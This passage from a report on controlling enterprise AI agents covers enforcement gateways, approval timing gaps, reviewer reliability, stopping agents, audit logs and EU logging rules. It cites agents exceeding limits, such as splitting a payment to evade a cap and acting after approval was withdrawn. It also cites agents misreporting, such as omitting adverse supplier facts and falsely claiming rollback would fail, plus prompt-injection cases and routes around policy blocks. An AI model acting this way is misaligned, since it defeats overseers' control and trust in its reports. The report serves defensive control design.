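Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, did better on the same cases. It made four errors: it held one acceptable action and sent three prohibited ones to review instead of denying them. This suggests that a model's judgement can sometimes beat fixed rules. However, a system could wrongly allow an action in only 70 of the cases, so a perfect record on those is weak evidence for either approach. A company could reasonably let a model help staff work through the held cases while fixed rules keep blocking the prohibited ones.

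A correct decision doesn't protect a system if the agent can act without it. He and Yu tested whether KedgeFlow enforces its decisions by making 6,560 competing attempts to use 82 single-use permissions. Each permission worked exactly once. When 32 copies of one request reached the gateway together, the target changed only once. The gateway also rejected requests with altered parameters before they used up any permission. In another test, He and Yu wrote a deliberately lax policy, and KedgeFlow carried out a harmful action that the policy allowed.

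He and Yu ran all their KedgeFlow tests on one computer, with a mock target, scripted approvals and a script in place of a compromised model. Three attempts to reach the target directly failed, but that doesn't show that every other route is blocked. Before relying on KedgeFlow, a company would need to identify every client that can cause each protected effect, who holds the credentials, and what the target itself enforces. He and Yu did not test whether an operating system would keep those credentials away from an agent, or what happens after a crash.

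Fatmi reports similar tests of Faramesh. None of 10,000 direct calls to a tool succeeded without a permit, and the system denied or deferred all 200 actions when the authorisation process timed out or someone switched it off. But Fatmi also reports coverage of 0.9993 in normal operation. Taken literally, the paper's definition of coverage means that seven in 10,000 attempts ran without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes the gap to deliberate faults and malformed requests in the test, but an examiner would want to see each of those cases explained. The design also assumes that the software running the tools obeys the decision and that the boundary lies on every path.

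Tallam's architecture would let a company intervene earlier. One component makes the decisions, and existing controls on networks, identities, devices and data enforce them. The company can intervene at seven points: when the agent forms a plan, retrieves information, selects a tool, fills in the arguments, commits the action, receives the result and completes the record. Intervening early helps when actions are allowed separately but not together. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and to send email, but not to email a summary of that file to an outsider.

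Outside controls can act at those points only if the agent's runtime, the software that runs its loop, gives them access. Tallam writes that every runtime exposes the moment of commitment but few expose the plan, and thinks a company with access only to the moment of commitment would get only a fraction of the architecture's value. That may be too pessimistic for many business rules. Zhou and Zhang describe monitors that record earlier calls and enforce rules across them. Such a monitor could block the email because it had recorded the agent reading the file.

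In Tallam's test of the decision-making component, which used simulated agents and controls, an average decision took 5 to 15 microseconds. VeriWeave's complete service took about 10 milliseconds in a light test. Speed is unlikely to be a problem for an agent that makes 408 changes a day, although looking up data in slow company systems could add to these times.

### When a vendor's agent reveals nothing

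Many companies will buy agents instead of building them, and a vendor may not reveal its agent's prompts, code or plans. Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* argues that common approaches to governance fail for such agents, because they assume a company can observe or intercept what goes on inside the agent. The buyer gets "a capability boundary and a set of claims about behavior" and cannot verify the claims.

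Forrester illustrates the problem with a company that caps each transaction at $1,000. When asked to pay $5,000, the agent makes five transfers of $1,000, and each one passes the check. Someone who could read the agent's plan might spot this, but Forrester also describes a solution that doesn't require the plan. The system that runs the payment process ties each payment to an invoice number and accepts only one payment per invoice, so the second transfer fails however the agent splits the work.

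The same reasoning applies to other effects. A gateway can withhold the credential for a tool, and a database can limit how many customer records one account retrieves in a day. If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the company may be able to enforce controls only in its own systems, so it should not give the vendor a credential broader than the task requires. The objection is therefore weaker than it seems for payments, deletions and bulk exports, because the company controls the systems that carry them out.

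It is much stronger where the agent's output is advice. In another of Forrester's examples, an agent asks a manager to approve a supplier and mentions the low price and fast delivery, but leaves out pending litigation and a failed quality audit. The approval step works as designed, and the manager still makes a bad decision. A company can reduce this risk by filling the approval screen from its own supplier records, so the manager doesn't depend on the agent's summary, but it still won't know what the agent found elsewhere and left out.

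Some vendors offer to take over the planning and give the third-party agent only approved steps. Forrester points out that this removes the ability that made the agent worth buying.

### Testing one accounts-payable rule

Suppose the invented company adopts the rule from Koch's case study, so that any payment above €5,000 needs approval from a member of the finance team. If the rule appears only in the agent's prompt, it meets none of the four conditions. A check on the agent's payment tool is better, because it doesn't rely on the model to follow the rule. But if the payment system also accepts spreadsheets of payments, and the agent's account can upload them, the agent could pay €50,000 without calling the payment tool.

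The company should put the check in the payment system, at the step that assembles the 16:00 run. Every payment passes through that step, including those from spreadsheets and employees. The check adds up all payments against the same invoice, so four payments of €5,000 towards a €20,000 invoice need approval. The agent also enters invoices, so it could register one bill as four. Adding a weekly total for each supplier would catch that, but it would also hold more payments. Approvals must come from a system the agent's account cannot write to, and that account must not be able to change the threshold.

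If the approval system is down at 16:00, payments above the threshold wait for the next day's run and the others go out as usual. With 20 invoices above the threshold each day, 20 suppliers get their money a day late. If the check failed open, the company would send at least €100,000 without approval.

Examiners can test the rule in a copy of the payment system by requesting a €6,000 payment through every route they can find, splitting a large invoice, reusing an old approval for a different supplier and switching off the approval system just before the run. The rule counts as enforced only if the payment system holds the money each time. Even then, payments below the threshold can go to the wrong bank account, so changes to bank details need their own enforced rule.

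## Does an approval still hold when the action takes effect, and can the agent be stopped in time?

A control can correctly approve a payment and still let a wrong one through, because something may change between the approval and the transfer. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In the classic case, a program checks that it may open a file, and an attacker swaps the file before the program opens it. Agents are prone to this because they often read an approval, continue planning and act on the approval much later.

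### Deciding and acting in one step or two

Fernandez ties admissibility to the moment of change and models a system as a set of states, with two kinds of action that move it from one state to another. Agent actions go through the control, but environment actions, such as another user's payment or an administrator's edit, bypass it, and it can't prevent or delay them. The predicate Adm(s, a) is true if the rules permit action a in state s.

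In what Fernandez calls a split system, the control records a decision and the system carries it out later, so environment actions can happen in between. A system with an atomic decision boundary prevents this by deciding and acting in one indivisible step.

Fernandez proves that a split system can always commit an inadmissible action if the environment is free to act at the worst moment. The paper's example is an agent that transfers money from a shared ledger. With invented amounts, the sequence goes like this:

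1. The account holds €10,000 and the agent asks to transfer €8,000. The balance covers it, so Adm is true and the control records "allow".
2. Before the transfer happens, another agent uses €5,000 from the same account to repay a loan.
3. The system acts on the recorded "allow" and transfers €8,000. Adm is now false, and the account is €3,000 overdrawn.

An atomic system can't produce this sequence. If the transfer comes first, the balance is still €10,000 and the transfer is allowed. If the loan repayment comes first, the system checks the request against a balance of €5,000 and refuses it or refers it to a person.

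The proof also applies to actions that don't involve money. It requires an action that the control would allow and an environment action that can make that same action inadmissible. (Fernandez's written assumptions don't quite require both conditions to concern the same action and state, but the proof relies on it.) A more detailed rule would not have helped, because the decision in step 1 was correct. Checking the balance again just before the transfer would narrow the gap, but the loan repayment could still fall between the second check and the transfer.

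### Closing the gap

Databases have had tools for this for decades. A lock stops anyone else from changing the balance until the transfer is complete. A transaction can group the check and the transfer so that they succeed or fail together. A conditional write makes a change only if a stated condition still holds, such as the supplier record still being at version 7. Fernandez counts all three as ways to build an atomic boundary, if they cover the check as well as the change. A company that gets permission from a separate policy engine and then starts a database transaction still has a two-step system.

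The condition also has to include everything the rule depends on. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of an agent that prepares a software release before the owner withdraws approval. The software hasn't changed, so a check on its version passes and the release goes ahead without permission.

Santos-Grueiro compared defences on three small systems, with four authorised and four unauthorised cases on each. Without any defence, all 12 unauthorised changes went through. A recheck before the change stopped only three, and it missed every case in which circumstances changed after the recheck. When the target system checked the full set of conditions in the same operation as the change, it stopped all 12 unauthorised changes and still carried out the 12 authorised ones.

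This is harder when the approval and the record are in different systems, because a lock in the payment system can't stop the purchasing department from blocking a supplier in its own software. In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the approval service issues a reservation that covers one exact change, works once and expires quickly. The target system uses up the reservation as it makes the change. If someone withdraws approval after the reservation is issued, the change can still go ahead until the reservation expires, so the company knows the longest time that a withdrawn approval can still be used.

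Strict conditions also cause refusals. When 16 workers tried to change the same record at once, each relying on its current version, one succeeded and the other 15 had to start again. An agent that edits supplier records one at a time would rarely have this problem.

Fernandez classifies several widely used access controls as split, including Amazon's permission system and the policy engines OPA and Cedar. OPA or Cedar can still supply the decision inside a larger system that is atomic. The only system the paper classifies as fully atomic is Fernandez's own, so buyers have reason to treat the classification with some caution, though the argument doesn't depend on that product. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) describes that system as issuing a single-use token for each admitted action.

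### How much the theorem settles

The theorem is nearly true by definition. Fernandez defines a split system as one that lets the environment act between decision and execution, and any repair that prevents this makes the system atomic. The theorem is still useful to examiners, who can ask what could change between each check and its effect, and what prevents that change.

Atomicity doesn't make a rule correct. If the agent has entered the wrong bank account number and the balance is sufficient, an atomic system will still pay the wrong account. The theorem also doesn't apply to rules whose result can't change between the check and the action, such as a ban on cash payments.

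The theorem also doesn't show how often the gap causes harm. Fernandez acknowledges that in a less hostile environment the guarantee becomes probabilistic. Suppose that one in 2,000 of the invented company's payments becomes inadmissible between a check at 10:00 and the payment run at 16:00. With 400 payments a day, the company would send an average of one inadmissible payment every five working days. Rechecking one second before the run would make the gap 21,600 times shorter. If such changes came at random times, the company would then expect one inadmissible payment in about 430 years. A late recheck is therefore probably good enough for blocked suppliers.

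It isn't good enough for the account balance, because all 400 payments draw on the same account at 16:00. Checks that run in parallel could each pass even if the account doesn't hold enough for all the payments. The calculation also fails if an attacker can choose the timing.

Published measurements don't give a general rate either. *Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes several defences, including merging the tool that checks with the tool that acts. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the defences together reduced the share of runs with this kind of flaw from 12% to 8% on a benchmark of 66 tasks. That is a modest gain, and because the tasks were chosen to expose the flaw, the results can't show how common it is elsewhere.

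Newer models handle withdrawn approvals well if they are notified. In one of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, the instructions permitted a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. The owner then withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed the task without authority in 30 of 36 runs when it received no notice, and in none when it did. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a notice reduced the number from 25 to one. But an approval can be withdrawn after the model last checks it, so the target system still has to check that the approval holds.

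Approvals may fail more often because they never covered the action than because the facts changed after approval. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 published security flaws in three agent products. In five, an approval remained in force after the facts changed, such as when someone rewrote a script that a user had approved. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with arguments that the approval screen left out. Thirteen of the 17 flaws were in OpenClaw, so the proportions may not apply to other products. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested whether software for running agents carries out exactly the action a person approved. Of the eight measurable cases, three passed, one passed partly and four failed.

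### When a person approves later

A control that can't decide may escalate the request to a person, which lengthens the gap before the action takes effect. If an agent requests a payment at 10:00 and the manager approves it at 14:00, the system's state may have changed in those four hours. Fernandez proves that escalation preserves the guarantee only if the system checks the action against the current state when the person approves it, in the same step that carries it out. The manager's approval confirms that the company wants the payment, but the software must still check that the payment is admissible at that moment.

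Some popular tools don't check whether an approval still holds before acting on it. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, can pause an agent until a person approves its request, but Santos-Grueiro found that LangChain doesn't recheck anything when the agent resumes. In a test where the owner changed the facts during the pause, all 28 affected writes went through. Adding a check at the target blocked all of them.

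*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a stricter design, which ties each approval to the system's state at the time of approval and lets the agent use it only once. If a manager approves a payment to a supplier and the company then blocks that supplier, the approval no longer works.

While an action waits for approval, other work can continue. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends suspending only the steps that depend on that action, then re-evaluating them against current data once someone decides.

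### What reviewers catch

Human approval works only if people notice the bad requests. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers using Claude Code, replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic reports that the testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and that the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

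Anthropic used these results to justify making the automatic reviewer the default, and the testers had no code of their own at risk, so the gap may be smaller in practice. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Reviewers in other studies did better but were still unreliable. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task. People who had to approve every action let through about 40% of the excessive ones. A second group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They saw fewer prompts but approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Both groups reported feeling in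 control. Some of the excessive actions were mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, so not every approval was a mistake.

The design of the approval screen seems to matter a lot. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, then ask to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request looks harmless on a screen that shows only the last step. In the study, 80 volunteers each used one of four screens to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

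| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

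Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The last gain, from the log to the arranged version, could be due to chance. Real approval screens often resemble the first row. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most production prompts show a raw command on a single line.

People did much better in this study than in Anthropic's, perhaps because half of the requests here were unsafe, whereas Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among many routine ones. The studies differ in too many ways to prove that rarity was the cause, but wrong bank details are also rare, so a finance team could well perform closer to the lower figure.

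Many users eventually stop reviewing the agent's actions. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and files, and in 80 of them the agent's actions had been approved automatically. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing an automated system also wears down the skills needed to oversee it.

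IMDA advises companies to track how often reviewers reject or modify an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. Both figures are hard to interpret on their own. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts, but most of the requested actions are probably safe. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they do read some of what they are asked to approve. A company could better judge whether reviewers are paying attention by copying Anthropic's method and occasionally planting a harmless test request that they should reject.

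It can also ask reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests. For a change of bank details, someone in finance could type in the account number from the supplier's confirmation, and the software could compare it with the agent's version. With eight edits a day, this would take a few minutes.

### Stopping, revoking and cancelling

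If a bad action gets past the reviewers, the company has to stop the agent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classified 695 failures. In 60 of them, people had no meaningful chance to intervene before the action took effect, and in another 42, an attempt to stop the agent or take over from it failed.

Stopping the agent's program isn't enough to stop all its work. OpenAI warns that ending a task may leave a token valid in another service, while revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. Suppose a manager sees at 15:30 that the accounts-payable agent is scheduling duplicate payments, and clicks "stop". The agent's program ends, but a helper agent it started may still hold a valid token, so the manager revokes the token. The payment system has already accepted 60 duplicates and will send them at 16:00 without checking the token again, so someone has to cancel them separately.

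*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows that a message waiting in a queue can still cause a change after a controller has received confirmation of a cancellation, revoked the first token and seen the local program exit. In small tests without outside service providers, such a change still happened after cancellation alone and after the authority was withdrawn centrally. It failed only when the receiving system also refused anything issued under the old authority.

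Zhu and Wang's system traces each piece of work to the authority behind it, because shutting down everything the agent touched, though simpler, could halt legitimate work that other people had authorised. The system reports one of three results: the old authority can cause no more changes, it still can, or there isn't enough evidence to tell. An operator should treat the third result as a failed stop, even if no further changes have appeared.

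In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used frameworks for running agents. Five can pause for approval before an action, but in all five the pause held only the action awaiting approval. If an agent asked at the same moment to change a supplier's bank details and to email the supplier, the email could go out while a manager was still considering the change. Some frameworks also let an action finish after reporting that it had been cancelled or had timed out.

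When Khan ran live models on tasks that could provoke the fault, actions got past the approval step in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the fault didn't appear. Khan proposes a gate outside the framework that holds each action until someone approves or rejects it. The gate blocked all the violations as long as every action went through it.

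Work that an agent has delegated to other agents is the hardest to stop. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes revocation as largely unsolved where agents pass tokens to other agents without contacting the original issuer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that an agent coordinating others pass on a shutdown signal to them, and that every agent have a time limit in case the signal doesn't arrive.

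Examiners can test all this with a drill. They have the agent queue several payments and start a helper, press "stop" before the work finishes, and check which payments the payment system still accepts. They should repeat the drill because these faults depend on timing. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which examines the software around the model, reports that one of its own stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, with no identified cause.

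### How many writes happen before the stop?

A simple formula gives the exposure:

writes before the stop = write rate × time to stop

An agent that makes 2 writes a second and takes 90 seconds to stop will make 180 writes. Stopping time is measured from the first wrong write until the target system accepts no more, so it includes the time before anyone notices. If the alert took 60 seconds to appear, the operator took 20 seconds to decide and the stop took 10 seconds to work, an instant decision would still leave time for 140 writes. Queued work adds to the total if nobody cancels it.

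The accounts-payable agent is much slower. It makes 408 writes in an eight-hour day, or about one every 71 seconds, so a stop that takes 90 seconds would let through one or two writes at the average rate. But the payment system sends about 400 payments at 16:00, and a stop at 16:01 would recall none of them. If the company discovers a wrong bank account number after ten working days, the agent will have made 4,080 writes, including 80 edits to supplier records that someone has to check.

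Human reaction therefore can't be the only control on fast actions, and limits that work without a person are more dependable. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* suggests credentials that allow a fixed number of operations. With a limit of 20, the agent in the first example would have to stop after ten seconds, even if nobody had noticed a problem. A rate limit of one write every ten seconds would reduce the 180 writes to nine. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that the safest design is sometimes a machine that stops itself before calling a person. For example, the payment system could suspend the agent's account after the fifth supplier edit in ten minutes and then alert the finance team. If nobody is available to answer, IMDA advises denying the action by default.

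Even one irreversible write may do unacceptable harm, and stopping the agent after the money has left can't undo the payment. The control has to come before the effect, as a block, an approval or a delay. The invented company already has a delay because payments wait for the 16:00 run, but a payment scheduled at 15:59 waits only one minute. If payments scheduled after 15:00 waited for the next day's run, the finance team would always have at least an hour to find a mistake and cancel the payment.

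## What evidence must be recorded, and who can rely on it?

Suppose someone in finance checks the scheduled payments in that last hour and doesn't recognise a supplier's bank account number. To decide whether to cancel the payment, they need to know which document the number came from, who approved the change and what the number was before. If the company kept only a transcript and a list of tool calls, finding out could take longer than an hour.

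An evidence record should make these questions quick to answer. It may also have to convince people who weren't there, such as an external auditor or an unpaid supplier, who have less reason to trust the company's account.

### One record for one supplier edit

Here is an invented record of a change to a supplier's bank details. Under the rule, both the supplier and a member of the finance team must confirm the change.

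| Question | Entry in the record |
|---|---|
| Who asked for the change? | Supplier 20417, in letter D-88213, which Ana Ruiz in purchasing filed at 09:40 |
| Which agent and version acted? | Accounts-payable agent, model release 5.1, instructions version 14 |
| Under what authority? | The agent's own account, with permission to change this supplier's bank details once before 12:00 |
| What did the agent propose? | Replace the account ending 3391 with the account ending 7702 |
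| What was the decision, and why? | Allow, under version 5 of the bank-details rule, with signed confirmations from the supplier (C-519) and Jonas Meyer in finance |
| What was the prior state? | Version 7 of the supplier record, with a fingerprint of its contents |
| What changed? | The supplier system saved version 8 at 11:31:04, as transaction 771204 |
| What else belongs to this task? | Task 6620, including an attempt at 10:05 that the rule blocked because the confirmations were missing |

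Most of these fields match a proposal by Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, who reviewed 24 sources and drew up a minimum bundle of evidence for actions with outside consequences. The bundle has seven elements:

- the acting identity and the scope of its authority
- the policy that applied and the decision under it
- a reference to the state before the action
- the exact action, with its parameters
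- any approval, override or exception
- an identifier from the outside system, such as a purchase-order number
- a link to the rest of the agent's trace, with optional proof that a control really ran

The invented record also includes the versions of the model and its instructions. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) include both in their own record in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* and warn that a provider can update a model without notice.

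Koch and Wellbrock haven't tested the bundle. They predict that companies with complete bundles will settle disputes more cheaply, but leave that to later studies. In one of their examples, a procurement agent pauses for approval and stores the approval token, but not who gave the approval or what the budget and supplier list looked like at the time. Without those records, the company can't prove the purchase was proper, even if it was.

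*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point more formally. When an auditor checks a rule against a record, the result can be "complied", "violated" or "undecidable". If the records always omit a field that the rule depends on, the result is undecidable however many events the company logs. Suppose the invented company forbids people from approving their own requests to change bank details, but never records who approved each request. At eight supplier edits a day, it would have about 2,000 edits after a year and be unable to check the rule for any of them.

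The record should also include blocked attempts. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked, rewrites the email and gets approval on the second try. An auditor who sees only the final email can't tell whether the agent fixed a problem or found a way around the policy.

### Attempts, effects and explanations

Darapaneni and colleagues distinguish the text a model produces, the decision to adopt it as the next step, and the tool call that uses real credentials. A gateway log usually covers the tool call and the control's decision on it. The log doesn't prove that anything changed, because the connection may have dropped after the gateway approved the request, or the supplier system may have rejected it.

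Proof of an effect has to come from the system where it happened, so the bundle includes an outside identifier. With transaction number 771204, an auditor can check the supplier system's history to see whether the account number changed.

Changes can also happen without a matching record of an attempt. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that tools may operate outside the boundary a company monitors. The invented company could catch some of these cases by comparing the gateway's records with those of the target systems every evening. If the gateway allowed 408 writes and the target systems recorded 409 under the agent's account, one change probably bypassed the gateway.

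Even the target system can prove only what it observes. For example, the payment system's records can show that it sent €2,500 to the account ending 7702, but not that the account belongs to the supplier.

The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence than either log. Replit's agent told its user that rollback would not work, but the rollback worked. The agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs. An explanation can still give an investigator a starting point. If the agent writes that it found the account number in an email, the investigator can check whether it opened that email.

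### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its own log can accidentally destroy the evidence of a mistake. In a hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate, an organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. The agencies advise running agents in isolated environments without write access to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

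In the accounts-payable scenario, the gateway should log the proposal and the decision, and the supplier system's log should provide proof of the change. The agent's account should not have permission to edit either log. The agent can still influence what the logs contain, because it fills in the tool call. The gateway should therefore look up facts such as the current version of the supplier record itself, instead of copying them from the agent's request.

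The order of events matters as well. If software writes the record only after the action, a crash between the two leaves a change with no evidence behind it. It is safer to make permission to act depend on an open record:

1. The gateway saves the proposal, the authority, the prior state and the decision.
2. The log confirms that it has stored them.
3. The gateway fetches the credential and sends the request.
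4. The supplier system returns a transaction number, which closes the record.

If each step has a start marker and an end marker, a record with only a start marker points to an action whose result is unknown, and someone can check the supplier system. Nian and colleagues point out that without these markers, an auditor may be unable to tell a step that never happened from one that nobody recorded.

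This arrangement fails closed, so the agent has to stop whenever the log is unavailable. A one-hour log outage would delay about 51 of the invented company's writes.

### What tamper protection can and can't reveal

Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a log on four levels. At the lowest level, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace. At the second, an append-only store prevents people from deleting or reordering entries. At the third, a hash chain links the entries mathematically. At the fourth, digital signatures let an outsider verify the entries without relying on the system that produced them.

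In a hash chain, each entry has a fingerprint, or hash, that also covers the fingerprint before it:

fingerprint of entry n = H(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same result. If someone changes the account number in entry 200, the entry's fingerprint changes and no longer matches the one used in entry 201. Anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

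An intruder who controls the whole store can get around this by changing entry 200 and recalculating every later fingerprint. The intruder can also delete the most recent entries, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. The usual remedy is to regularly copy the newest fingerprint to a place the intruder can't reach. If the invented company sent a copy to its external auditor every hour, the auditor could detect changes to any entries except those added since the last copy.

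A chain can't reveal an action that was never logged, and it preserves false entries along with true ones. It also can't expose an attacker who acts through the agent's account, as in the earlier procurement example, or restore an entry that someone has altered.

How much protection a record needs depends on who has to believe it. An append-only log is probably enough for a finance team tracing an account number the same afternoon. A supplier disputing a missing payment has good reason to want more, since the company's administrators might be able to rewrite the log. A signature helps if those administrators can't use the signing key. But the company could still sign a false record, so the supplier has better assurance if an independent party has held a fingerprint of the record since the day of the change.

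### What the experiments measured

Nian and colleagues tested whether software could keep signed, hash-chained records without slowing an agent down. Their program, Aegis, scans each tool call for signs of risk and enforces the operator's policies. It records the tool, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision.

Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 consecutive calls, and 99% of the delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. At the median, the invented company's 408 daily writes would be delayed by a total of about 3.4 seconds a day. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a set the researchers put together, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, it would flag about five of the company's legitimate writes each day.

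Speed is therefore a poor reason not to keep records. The experiments are much less informative about whether the records are good enough. The researchers built Aegis themselves and acknowledge they haven't demonstrated a complete audit, in which someone uses the records of a system with known violations to reach a defensible verdict.

Aegis also recorded only part of the chain of delegation behind each call, although it did record which component made the call. In an example from Darapaneni and colleagues, a state revenue department uses three agents to handle complaints. One complaint has a scanned attachment with hidden text ordering a refund of 5,000 rupees. The first agent summarises the attachment, the second turns the summary into a request, and the third has the tool that issues refunds. A record of the last step alone would show a routine request from another agent. An auditor needs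 an entry for every handoff to trace the request back to the attachment.

If the logs are missing, an auditor may still be able to estimate which agent wrote which part of a text, provided the text contains hidden statistical patterns and the auditor has the right key. Another experiment from the same group tested this with four to six agents. The method attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly across the main settings, but in a harder test with every agent identifier removed, agent-level attribution was only 22% to 24%. The method can't establish whether an action complied with a policy, so it can't replace a log.

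### How much to record

Recording everything an accounts payable agent reads and writes, in case of future questions, would create a second copy of every invoice, email and bank account number. Some suppliers are sole traders, whose bank details are personal data, and EU data-protection law expects companies to keep no more personal data than they need. Recording everything can also make the evidence harder to find. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that agents' logs are often very large, repetitive and loosely structured. Darapaneni and colleagues add that a company that logs everything for debugging and never deletes it may later have to produce it all in a lawsuit.

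The record often needs only references and details of the decision. Darapaneni and colleagues suggest storing a fingerprint and identifier for each document instead of its text. They would keep the content only if someone stored, sent or relied on the agent's output, or if the control denied the request or referred it to a person. The company could then delete content early and keep the references for as long as the law requires. It should restrict who can read the log and record who does.

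The invented record contains the last four digits of each account number and refers to versions 7 and 8 of the supplier record, where authorised staff can look up the rest.

A reference is useful only while the thing it refers to exists. If the supplier system overwrites version 7, the company can use the fingerprint to check a guess at the old account number, but can't read the number from it. Plain fingerprints also hide short numbers poorly. Someone who stole a copy of the log could try all ten billion ten-digit account numbers on an ordinary computer, so the company should use a secret key when calculating the fingerprints.

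Some questions, such as whether the agent misread an invoice, can't be answered without the content itself. Nian and colleagues also favour redaction and selective recording, but acknowledge that they haven't established which of these methods leave enough detail for an audit.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains three logging duties, all for systems it classifies as high-risk. As of December 2026, none applies yet.

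The first, on design, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on the market, and monitor its operation. The Act doesn't require hash chains or a copy of the prior state, so a system could comply without recording enough to answer many of the questions about a supplier edit.

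The other two duties concern retention. Providers, the companies that supply high-risk systems, must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Other EU or national law, especially data-protection law, can change the period. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records they already maintain under financial services law. A deployer whose agent runs on a vendor's servers may control few of the logs, so its contract should give it access to the rest.

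These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment postponed them, and it came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets two new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
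| AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The duties apply to systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that starts using an agent to screen job applicants in November 2027 might avoid the duties for a while, though agents change so often that the exemption may not last. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

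An agent that pays a company's suppliers doesn't appear to fall into any of these categories, so the invented company will probably never have a logging duty under the AI Act. It still needs the evidence, and should keep it for longer than six months. Otherwise, an auditor reviewing the previous year's accounts in March would find no logs for supplier edits made before September.

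## Which of an agent's actions can be undone?

A company may be unable to reverse an agent's change even if an evidence record shows what the agent changed and what was there before. "Undo" can refer to three operations. Restoring returns a record or file to its exact earlier state. Compensating leaves the original action in the history and offsets it with a new one, such as a refund. Repairing the agent's context removes a mistake from the text the model is working from, so that the agent doesn't build on it.

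Repairing an agent's context doesn't undo what the agent has done. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, point out that software can always cut the context back to an earlier step, but can reverse only some of the agent's effects on the world. They also argue that a better model can't make an action easier to undo once the agent has taken it. Only different tools can, such as a booking system with a cancel function. This follows almost directly from their definitions, but it matters to buyers because a stronger model may make fewer wrong payments without making those payments any easier to recover.

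Agent research has not focused on undoing actions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks and describes rollback as the rarest capability.

### What exact restoration requires

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for restoring a state exactly:

- The company recorded the prior state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
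- The same actor already has authority to write that state back, without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

Suppose the accounts-payable agent wrongly replaces a supplier's account number ending 3391 with one ending 7702. To undo the change, the supplier system must have kept the full old number, because the evidence record holds only the last four digits.

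The company requires the supplier and the finance team to confirm any change of bank details, including a return to the old number. The agent therefore can't undo the change alone, and the second requirement fails. The company could make an exception for restoring the previous version, as long as no payment has used the new number. At 16:00 the third requirement fails too, because the bank acts on the wrong number.

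### Five classes of reversibility

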